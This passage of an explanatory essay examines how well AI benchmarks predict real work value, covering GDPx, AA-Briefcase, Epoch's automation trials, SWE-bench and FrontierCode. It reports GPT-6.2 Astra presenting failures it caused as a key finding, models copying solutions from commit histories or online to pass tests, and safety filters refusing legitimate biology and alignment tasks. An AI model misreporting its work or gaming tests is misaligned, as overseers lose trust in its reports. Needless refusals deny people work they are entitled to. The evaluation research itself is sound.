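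Zhu extracted three factors anyway, as an exploratory step, and all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. AA-Omniscience, a general-knowledge test, also loaded most heavily on that factor, and more heavily than either tau-bench test did, so it is hard to describe the factor as skill at paid work.

To test the final prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using configurations left out when fitting the method. A plain average of the eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation, while three factors predicted 81%. This reduced the average squared error by 0.037, in units where a benchmark's variance is 1. On a test whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5.

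Two linear methods gave this result, but two methods based on decision trees gave the opposite, with squared error rising by 0.23 and 0.18 when they used three factors instead of the plain average. The tree methods were also less accurate than the linear ones when using the plain average, so Zhu had some reason to prefer the linear methods, especially with only 96 configurations. But the plan did not specify which method would determine the conclusion.

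The two tests can have opposite results and both be correct, because benchmarks may share enough extra structure to improve a prediction slightly but too little to stand out from chance as a separate factor. The extra structure wasn't specific to economic benchmarks, since using three factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average.

The 77% is probably the more important number for an employer, but it has two caveats. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so Terminal-Bench scores could help predict GDPval scores. It is unknown how well academic tests alone would predict economic scores. Release date and model size alone predicted 46% of the variation, which is little help to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

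### Benchmarks for single occupations

A test written for a particular occupation might capture something about work that a general score misses. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) presents such tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with at least 50 requests per occupation.

They had a language model play a worker and write a chatbot request that had saved the worker time on one of the occupation's tasks. They first asked for a request that had saved 90% to 100% of the time, and accepted a smaller saving if the result was unrealistic. A stronger model checked that someone in that job would do such work and that the request contained everything needed to answer it. Another model then compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They roughly estimate that writing the requests cost less than $1,000, compared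 with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

Wan and colleagues tested ten models, mostly older or cheaper ones. Within an occupation, model rankings on their test and on GDPval had an average correlation of 0.67. They also used general benchmarks to predict the same GDPval scores. Their own tests did as well or better in most comparisons, and seven of nine were statistically significant.

This suggests that cheap, artificial requests can capture some of what GDPval measures, but the evidence comes from only ten models. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a 95% interval from nearly 0 to about 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them. Wan and colleagues also used an easier comparison than Zhu did, since they compared their tests with one general benchmark at a time, not with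 an average of many.

Their results also include a case where a general score and a work-like test rank models differently. They built 143 further benchmarks from real users' requests and tested ten models on them. A statistically clear leader emerged on 37 of these benchmarks, and on 35 it was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The ten models included OpenAI's o3, which scores higher on Epoch AI's index (about 147, compared with about 140 for gpt-oss-120b). gpt-oss-120b may be unusually good at everyday requests, or the model that judged the answers may have rated it higher for its style.

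### From one test to another, and from tests to firms

All of these studies relate tests to other tests. Wan and colleagues try to predict scores on GDPval, which is itself a benchmark. Zhu makes the same point about the leaderboard study, which does not establish whether the scores predict performance on independently assessed professional work. A correlation of 0.9 between two benchmarks would not show that a firm using the higher-scoring model finishes more work or spends less time checking it.

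Wan and colleagues also use a second method that is closer to real work, in which a simulated worker breaks a task into steps and estimates how much time a chatbot would save on each. They conclude that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. But a language model supplied both the original times and the savings, so this is a forecast rather than a measurement of actual work.

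The correlations also can't show what happens when a developer trains for one of the tests. In the invented table, each extra point on coding goes with about 0.73 extra points on contracts. Suppose a developer takes the 2025 model that scored 60 on both and trains it on coding tasks until it scores 80 on coding. Its contract score stays at 60 because the two skills are unrelated, although the correlation would predict a rise of about 15 points.

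The leaderboard wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the trained model's scores, 80 and 60, match those of an ordinary 2026 model. Adding it to the table lowers the correlation only from 0.73 to 0.72. If the developer also bought contract tasks and trained on those, both scores would rise together and the correlation would look as strong as before.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports something similar from a real experiment at Apple, in which models with 7 billion parameters learned from web pages chosen for their resemblance to a particular benchmark's training questions. Krakauer found only positive correlations, averaging 0.82, for eight benchmarks that include HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings, and MMLU, the set of exam questions.

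| Benchmark used to choose the training text | HellaSwag score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| Ten benchmarks, including both | 59.9 | 48.9 |

The model trained for HellaSwag had the best HellaSwag score in the table. Its MMLU score was close to the 25 or so it would get from guessing, even though scores on the two tests are positively correlated across ordinary models.

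The same experiment gives some support for training for many tests at once. In longer runs, training on text chosen for the ten benchmarks gave the best average on those ten (66.5), but only the third-best on 39 others (44.2, against 46.4 with text chosen for the 39). Training on text chosen for the 39 gave an average of 65.0 on the ten, slightly above the 64.8 from a strong general-purpose selection. Performance on unseen tests changed little as the target list grew to about five benchmarks, then rose steadily as more were added.

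These models were small, and the experiment changed their pretraining text rather than the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The experiments in which Mercor and Surge AI found partial transfer are closer to current practice.

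## What models achieve under workplace conditions

The research firm SemiAnalysis released a benchmark called GDPx in early November 2026. In one task, the model acts as a junior associate on a deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and it must find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files. Under30CEO, a website for company founders, contrasts this with GDPval, whose prompts contain every detail the model needs. Epoch AI had made a similar criticism of work-like benchmarks in February, calling their tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation" in a summary that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

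AA-Briefcase also requires models to find their own context. It comes from Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu studied. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes four business projects, each lasting several weeks, with two to five tasks a week and 91 in total. The model searches through Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, board papers and emails, without internet access. It can't ask for clarification, so when the brief is unclear it has to make an assumption and note it when handing in the files.

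In that respect the test is harder than office work, where a new consultant could ask a colleague. But it is also easier in one way, because the model may receive a standard version of the earlier work for later weeks, which keeps a mistake in week one from affecting week three.

On some newer tests, a single serious fault can also reduce the score to zero, however good the rest of the work is. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, a submission that invents something material, such as a court case, scores zero on the main measure. AutomationBench-AA sets goals the model must accomplish and rules about what it must not disturb, and a task scores zero if the model breaks any of the rules. A model that updated nine customer records correctly but sent a customer someone else's invoice could get zero. Mehta and Chen's PDF-trained model broke at least one rule in 40.0% of its AutomationBench tasks, so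 it could score at most 60% under AutomationBench-AA's scoring.

### Work judged by the standard for staff

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed repeatedly testing AI on tasks that people do regularly. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, first tried this on his own job in February 2026. The models failed all of his tasks, which included recreating the interactive web page for an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset.

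The Epoch Automation Reports extend the trial to other jobs at the organisation. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

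In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models' work on the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The authors consider this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that models may be meeting the easier criteria, so a score of 65% may mean they are much less than 65% of the way to automating the work.

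In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled, but the work could still have earned most of the marks under a rubric that rewarded a clear write-up and a sensible research question.

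The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. After seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a graphic too crowded to read easily, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Staff have partly automated that step in their daily work. The model is still well short of perfectly reliable, but anyone can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right for the page.

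On 17 November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's own capabilities index. This is direct evidence that a model can top an index of benchmarks and still fall short at a real workplace. But it comes from one small research organisation, and with so few tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of a few points between models means little.

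### How few tasks models finish

When Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Briefcase benchmark in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no model met half the criteria, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Artificial Analysis instead uses an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, as its headline figure. The rating combines the rubric results with judgements of which of two submissions has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives ratings of 1662 for Fable 5.1 and 1562 for GPT-6 Astra. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, but it doesn't measure whether either submission was fit to send to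 a client.

Three language models share the grading, partly to limit bias towards models from the same developer. The rubric graders receive the submission but not the source files it cites, and are instructed not to fail an item just because they can't check a source. A false but well-formed citation could therefore pass, unless the rubric contains the correct fact.

GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and gives models eight hours per task by default. Fourteen companies that sell training data wrote its 206 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

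*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reported that every model scored zero in law at launch and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Neither field gives partial credit by default. Safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have led at launch. Kan and colleagues consider the rankings with and without these fields both defensible. A biologist can't use a model that refuses to help, but a refusal doesn't show that the model is incapable.

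The zeros and the filters account for only part of the low scores. Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, and all eleven fields have equal weight, so it must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine. Even if the filters had reduced its score to zero in three of those, it would have averaged only 22% in the remaining six.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from projects that specialists had already completed, often over days or weeks. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out, and matching the colours. The benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 subfields, though 323 of them were awaiting final checks when the paper came out.

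OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the coding program Codex, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but below 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and below 10% on the hardest. The average full pass rate on the hardest tier was under 1% across the tested combinations of model and software.

These scores may even overstate the models' ability, because Sun and colleagues accept only work that a program or an unambiguous rubric can check. They would turn down "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept "reproduce this existing game", because a program can compare the copy's map with the original. This excludes much of the open-ended judgement that models had most trouble with at Epoch.

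### Average marks and full passes

A model's full pass rate can be far below its average score even when the graders make no mistakes. If a task has *n* criteria and a model meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With twenty criteria, each met 97% of the time, the model passes about 54% of tasks (0.97²⁰).

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Full pass rate, 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
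|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

When a model's average score rises from 90% to 97%, the share of twenty-criterion tasks it finishes rises from about one in eight to more than half. Steady gains in the average can therefore produce little finished work for a long time, then a lot quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues expect something like this at Epoch, with people handing over one task after another as models reach the required standard.

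However, the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A model that opens last year's accounts by mistake will get the revenue, the margin and the recommendation wrong together. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model may meet every criterion on an easy one and almost none on a hard one. Both effects concentrate the missed criteria in fewer tasks, which raises the full pass rate above what independence would predict.

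A model that meets an average of 97% of the twenty criteria per task could pass anywhere from 40% to 97% of tasks, if passing requires meeting every criterion. It misses an average of 0.6 criteria per task. If it never misses more than one on the same task, 60% of tasks contain a miss and 40% pass. If it instead misses all twenty on 3% of tasks, it passes the other 97%.

In Mercor's January experiment, GLM 4.6 started with an average score of 12.1%. If it had met each criterion independently of the others, it would have passed only about 0.2% of tasks even if each had just three criteria. It actually passed 3.8%. Employers therefore need to see both the average and the full pass rate, because they can't work out the second from the first. It also helps to know which criteria the model missed, since a missing page number and an invented court case may each count as one miss.

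### When a flawed draft saves time

A draft that fails the rubric may still save time. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to write a memo. Checking a model's draft takes one hour, and fixing it takes three more if it isn't good enough. Even if only 3% of drafts are good enough, the analyst spends an average of about 3.9 hours per memo (1 + 0.97 × 3), less than half of the original eight.

But suppose the full pass rate is still 3%, and the analyst can check the draft only by going back through the files, which takes five hours, and fixing it takes another four. The average time is then about 8.9 hours, and starting from scratch would have been quicker.

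Better models don't necessarily make checking easier. The Decoder reports that on AA-Briefcase, weaker models tended to miss relevant files or hand in unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from combining several sources. A reader would quickly notice the weaker models' failures, but would have to combine the same sources to find the stronger models' omissions.

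The reader will also miss some mistakes. If one memo in twenty contains a serious mistake that nobody catches, and each takes the firm 100 hours to fix, the firm loses an average of five hours per memo, which is more than the 4.1 hours saved in the first example. Analysts also miss mistakes in their own work, so the firm should count only the additional ones.

Repeated attempts have a similar problem. At launch, an average GDPx task cost $51.41 with Opus 5.5 and $16.29 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 10.9%. If those scores roughly match the share of tasks completed, each success cost about $430 with Opus and $150 with Carbon. That would be cheap for a day of expert work, but someone would have to find the success among eight or nine attempts. If each attempt took an hour to read, at $100 an hour, this would add more than $800.

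### Tests chosen for their difficulty

Kan and colleagues call difficulty the "single most notable thing" about GDPx, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that benchmark designers have to find areas where models still struggle. Choosing hard tasks is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes such benchmarks a poor sample of ordinary work. Under30CEO points out that many everyday jobs, such as drafting emails and summarising calls, are far simpler than anything in GDPx.

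Epoch's charting task shows how this can make results look worse. If the other 11 tasks average 65% and the chart would have scored 100%, putting it back would raise the average only to about 68%. But the average ignores how often staff do each task. If they make 50 basic charts for every 11 larger pieces of work, AI could do 50 of the 61 jobs, or 82%, while a test without the chart would show it doing none.

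Counting jobs can mislead in the opposite direction. If each chart takes 15 minutes and each larger piece takes two working days, the 50 charts account for only about 7% of the hours.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every test. SemiAnalysis chose fields in which it expects the most capable models to be most valuable, and left out government, real estate and insurance. A score of 12% on its test is therefore weak evidence of how models would perform in an insurance office. Agents' Last Exam requires tasks to match professional practice, take an expert substantial time, and allow clear checking. It doesn't require that models fail them, though anyone who quotes only the hardest tier is still selecting for difficulty. The objection applies least to Epoch's tasks, since its staff regularly do such work, and the models still didn't meet the standard.

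A low first score is also a poor predictor of how long models will keep failing. The best GDPx score rose from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after GDPx appeared, which left little time to train the model specifically for GDPx. But the companies that wrote the tasks also sell to developers, so OpenAI could have received similar material earlier.

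### Work tests in launch announcements

Developers now use these tests to promote their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. That lead was in the partial-credit score, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Sun and colleagues were judging by full passes when they warned that the hardest tier was far from solved. A lead on partial credit could mean that the model finishes more projects, or only that its unfinished work is more complete.

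The two scores also covered different sets of tasks. Astra's included all 122, but Fable's included only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113 (an invented figure), counting the nine as failures would lower its score to about 46%, and counting them as complete successes would raise it to about 54%. How the nine are counted could therefore change a 5.5-point gap by more than half.

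OpenAI also reported some stricter results. On AA-AnalystAgent, which consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. On Harvey LAB-AA, its pass rate was more than twice Fable 5.2's.

Sun and colleagues would welcome developers' attention to their benchmark because, they argue, progress speeds up and practical use often follows once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers. To protect the benchmark, they released only 150 of the task instances and plan to rotate private ones into the public set. This limits memorisation but does not limit training on similar projects.

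Astra's reception suggests that these tests may miss how well a model understands what its user wants. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and said that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. Kan and colleagues, whose GDPx benchmark Astra leads, agree that OpenAI's newest models are unpleasant to work with, and blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for the models to imitate. They still think that GDPx ranks the models correctly and that complaints on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to use.

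Both accounts are opinions rather than measurements. But the disagreement matters to employers, because a test that supplies written instructions and allows no conversation will rarely reveal whether a model misunderstands colleagues. If heavy training on graded tasks does produce models of this kind, Astra would be an example of the split Heiner described between scores and users' opinions.

### Evaluations without an automatic grader

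Some researchers have given up automatic grading. CRUX is a collaboration that tests AI "in real-world environments where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". It also collects earlier one-off experiments, such as Ho's attempt to automate his own job.

Epoch AI suggests evaluating models the way people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions using the same criteria they applied to contestants, criteria that organisers had refined over decades. A model could similarly try to publish a law review article or win a conference's best paper prize. An editor's decision, like a lesson plan's effect on students, would come too late to be much use in training.

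Epoch AI acknowledges that such evaluations take more time and money. Automated tests of long projects aren't cheap either. If the published GDPx average covers a single attempt, running Opus 5.5 three times on all 206 tasks would cost about $32,000. Running Fable 5 on the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks cost about $2,800, or just over $31 per task.

When people judge the models' work, most of the effort goes into reading it. Six models attempting Epoch's 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work. At an hour each, judging them would take one person more than a week and a half of full-time work. Epoch published two rounds of results within a month. Having each model attempt each task five times would give a much better idea of how reliable the models are, but the judge would then have 330 pieces to read.

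## Software engineering: passed tests, merged code and shipped products

Software is the best place to study how benchmark gains translate into an employer's output. AI developers have trained their models heavily on coding tasks, programmers use those models every day, and most stages of the work leave a record. A model's patch first has to pass the tests, and then a maintainer has to merge it into the project. If models help with enough patches, each developer may make more changes, the company may release more software, and more people may use it. Part of a benchmark gain can be lost at any of these stages.

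### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

Many of SWE-bench's original tasks were unfair to models. In one, a user reported that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, did nothing. The hidden test passed only if the fix displayed a warning whose exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reading each one. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The clean-up roughly doubled GPT-4o's score, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

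The programmers rated each task on whether its tests might reject a good fix. They could comment that a test was too easy to pass, but they didn't rate every task for that. The clean-up therefore made the benchmark fairer to models, but didn't necessarily make it harder for a bad fix to pass.

When OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Other developers kept reporting theirs, and in June R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

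Those scores are suspiciously high. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, and a model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%. If Anthropic ran all 500, Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. It may have guessed or memorized what the faulty tests required, or OpenAI may have wrongly classed some tasks as seriously faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

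Scale AI had meanwhile built a harder successor from less familiar code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage AI developers from training on them. The best models initially scored about 23%, when they already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

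Scores on SWE-bench Pro soon caught up, and the benchmark had its own faults. OpenAI's human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let an incomplete fix pass. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

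A test by the data company Snowflake suggests that models are also good at fixing private code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks made from changes that the company's engineers had merged, nearly all of them in a private codebase of 43 million lines, mostly Java and C++. Claude Opus 5, running in Snowflake's coding agent, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts.

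That is good evidence that the skill of passing tests carries over to code a model has never seen. It's weaker evidence about unsupervised work, because an engineer with three candidate patches and no hidden tests would have to work out which one was right. The agents also did worse on changes involving both languages, passing 55% of attempts, compared with 80% for changes in Java alone. As in SWE-bench, the tests decided what counted as solved, and no reviewer read the patches.

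### What maintainers refused

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects to review 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches addressed 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

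They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect one reviewer's taste, or standards that have changed since the merge. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points, which implies that maintainers would have accepted roughly 100 of the 265 passing patches.

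The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The tests should have caught the last two faults. SWE-bench was never meant to measure code quality, however, and models with similar scores can differ in it. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

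The passing patches that maintainers rejected were not necessarily useless. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers excused the absence of new tests, which a real project would often require, but they had to work without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

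METR's data provide only weak evidence that benchmark scores have become a worse guide over time, as Goodhart's law predicts. The models improved about 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. But this difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best of their time, and it reverses in scikit-learn.

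A wider gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates wouldn't show that passing patches had become less useful, because the gap can grow just because more patches pass. Suppose maintainers always reject half of the passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, or 32%, so its gap would be 16 points. Sonnet 4.5 passed on 66%, so its gap would be 33 points. The more useful question is whether training on SWE-bench-like tasks has lowered the share of passing patches that maintainers accept.

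### FrontierCode

Maintainers can't read every patch from every new model, so Cognition tried to write down their judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers divided their criteria into "blockers", which would stop them from merging a patch, and less important ones such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Programs check whether the code works and whether the patch changes more than it should. They also run the model's own tests on the old, broken code to check that they fail. A language model judges style.

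One task shows the kind of flaw that ordinary tests miss. The model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the rest straight to the error output. The result looks right on the screen, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as serious enough to block the code from being merged.

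To find weak criteria, each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, and also wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Most benchmarks have much weaker defences against reward hacking. Still, the maintainers set their criteria in advance and don't read the models' patches, so a FrontierCode score is a prediction of what they would decide.

The best model at the June launch, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with more projects and larger changes. It also has more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Cognition published scores for eight models on the new version and on its predecessor, FrontierCode 1.1:

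| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

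The models scored within 11 points of one another on the old version and are 28 points apart on the new one. An employer who chose Kimi K3 over Opus 5.5 based on the old scores, expecting slightly worse code for less money, might have been badly disappointed on larger jobs.

This has at least two possible explanations. Developers of the weaker models may have trained on tasks like those in the old version, which would have raised those models' scores on it more than their general skill. Or the old version may not have separated good models from mediocre ones well. Cognition favours the second explanation, but the scores alone can't rule out the first.

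Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. A patch that passes every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share of patches that pass must be at least as high as the score, and maintainers would not necessarily refuse the other 50.9%. If the passing patches averaged 85% of the marks, for example, about 58% of patches would have passed. It's also hard to know what a good human contributor would score, since METR's maintainers refused almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

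Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page says that the models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a score depends partly on the software around the model. Since version 1.1, runs that look up the solution online have scored zero.

Cognition has a little evidence that its benchmark scores match experience. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls that the previous Opus model scored around 10% on the hardest tasks and Fable 5 about 30%, which made the team suspect a bug. He says engineers there usually argue for weeks over whether a higher score means a better model, but this time their own use of the model agreed with the benchmark. Alberti helped build FrontierCode and was speaking to the model's maker, so his account may favor both the benchmark and the model.

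FrontierCode is already becoming a target. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites it to show that the cheaper Sol scores within half a point of Astra. If developers train against its published grading method, that might be welcome. Models would be rewarded for following a project's conventions, which passing tests alone doesn't require, so they should write code that maintainers prefer.

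### Whether developers get more done

METR had earlier run a randomised trial of how AI affects developers' speed, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

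Tasks were assigned at random, so differences in difficulty can't readily explain the slowdown. But the result applies to a small group of experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. At that time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the refusals by maintainers make the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who has to tidy up every patch may not save any time, even if the patch arrives quickly.

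METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), found signs of an improvement, but the experiment had become hard to run. Developers who had taken part before were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain may well have been larger. The result of the early 2025 trial is therefore out of date, but no equally reliable estimate has replaced it.

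*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted, or undone, did not rise.

This is evidence against the idea that AI only adds changes that later have to be reversed. It is weaker evidence of how much more the company produced, because the order gave developers a reason to raise the number of changes, which they can do by splitting one change in two. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the order would require a similar group of developers who received the order without the tools. Reversals are also a crude measure of quality, since programmers usually repair a clumsy change or live with it. And if the share of changes reversed stays the same while the total number of changes doubles, the company has twice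 as many reversals.

### Releases and downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Measuring all three shows where the gain shrinks. By the largest estimate, programmers produced 2.8 times as much activity but 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much activity per release. The releases may have been bigger or better. Programmers may also have discarded more of what the models wrote, or finished work may have been waiting for approval. Totals like these don't show which explanation is right, and a count of activity treats a discarded patch the same as one that reaches many users.

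Downloads are a less direct measure of a model's abilities. Making code easier to produce doesn't triple the number of problems users need to solve, and a new calendar app mostly takes users from other calendar apps. Downloads also miss some valuable work, such as security fixes and programs that firms write for their own staff.

### Very large rewrites

Some projects have sped up by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that the model made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two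 months by hand.

Both stories come from interested parties, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and neither has a comparison group. Firms also tend to put off such projects because they take months, so some of the "saved" time would never have been spent. Finishing the project is still a benefit if it was worth doing.

Results are comparable on MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which models recreate whole programs without seeing the original code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. No model completed any of the benchmark's largest programs, though Bun is more than 30 times the size of the toolkit. The Bun project had an engineer who could step in and the original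 code to translate from, so MirrorCode, which allows neither, can understate what a firm would get.

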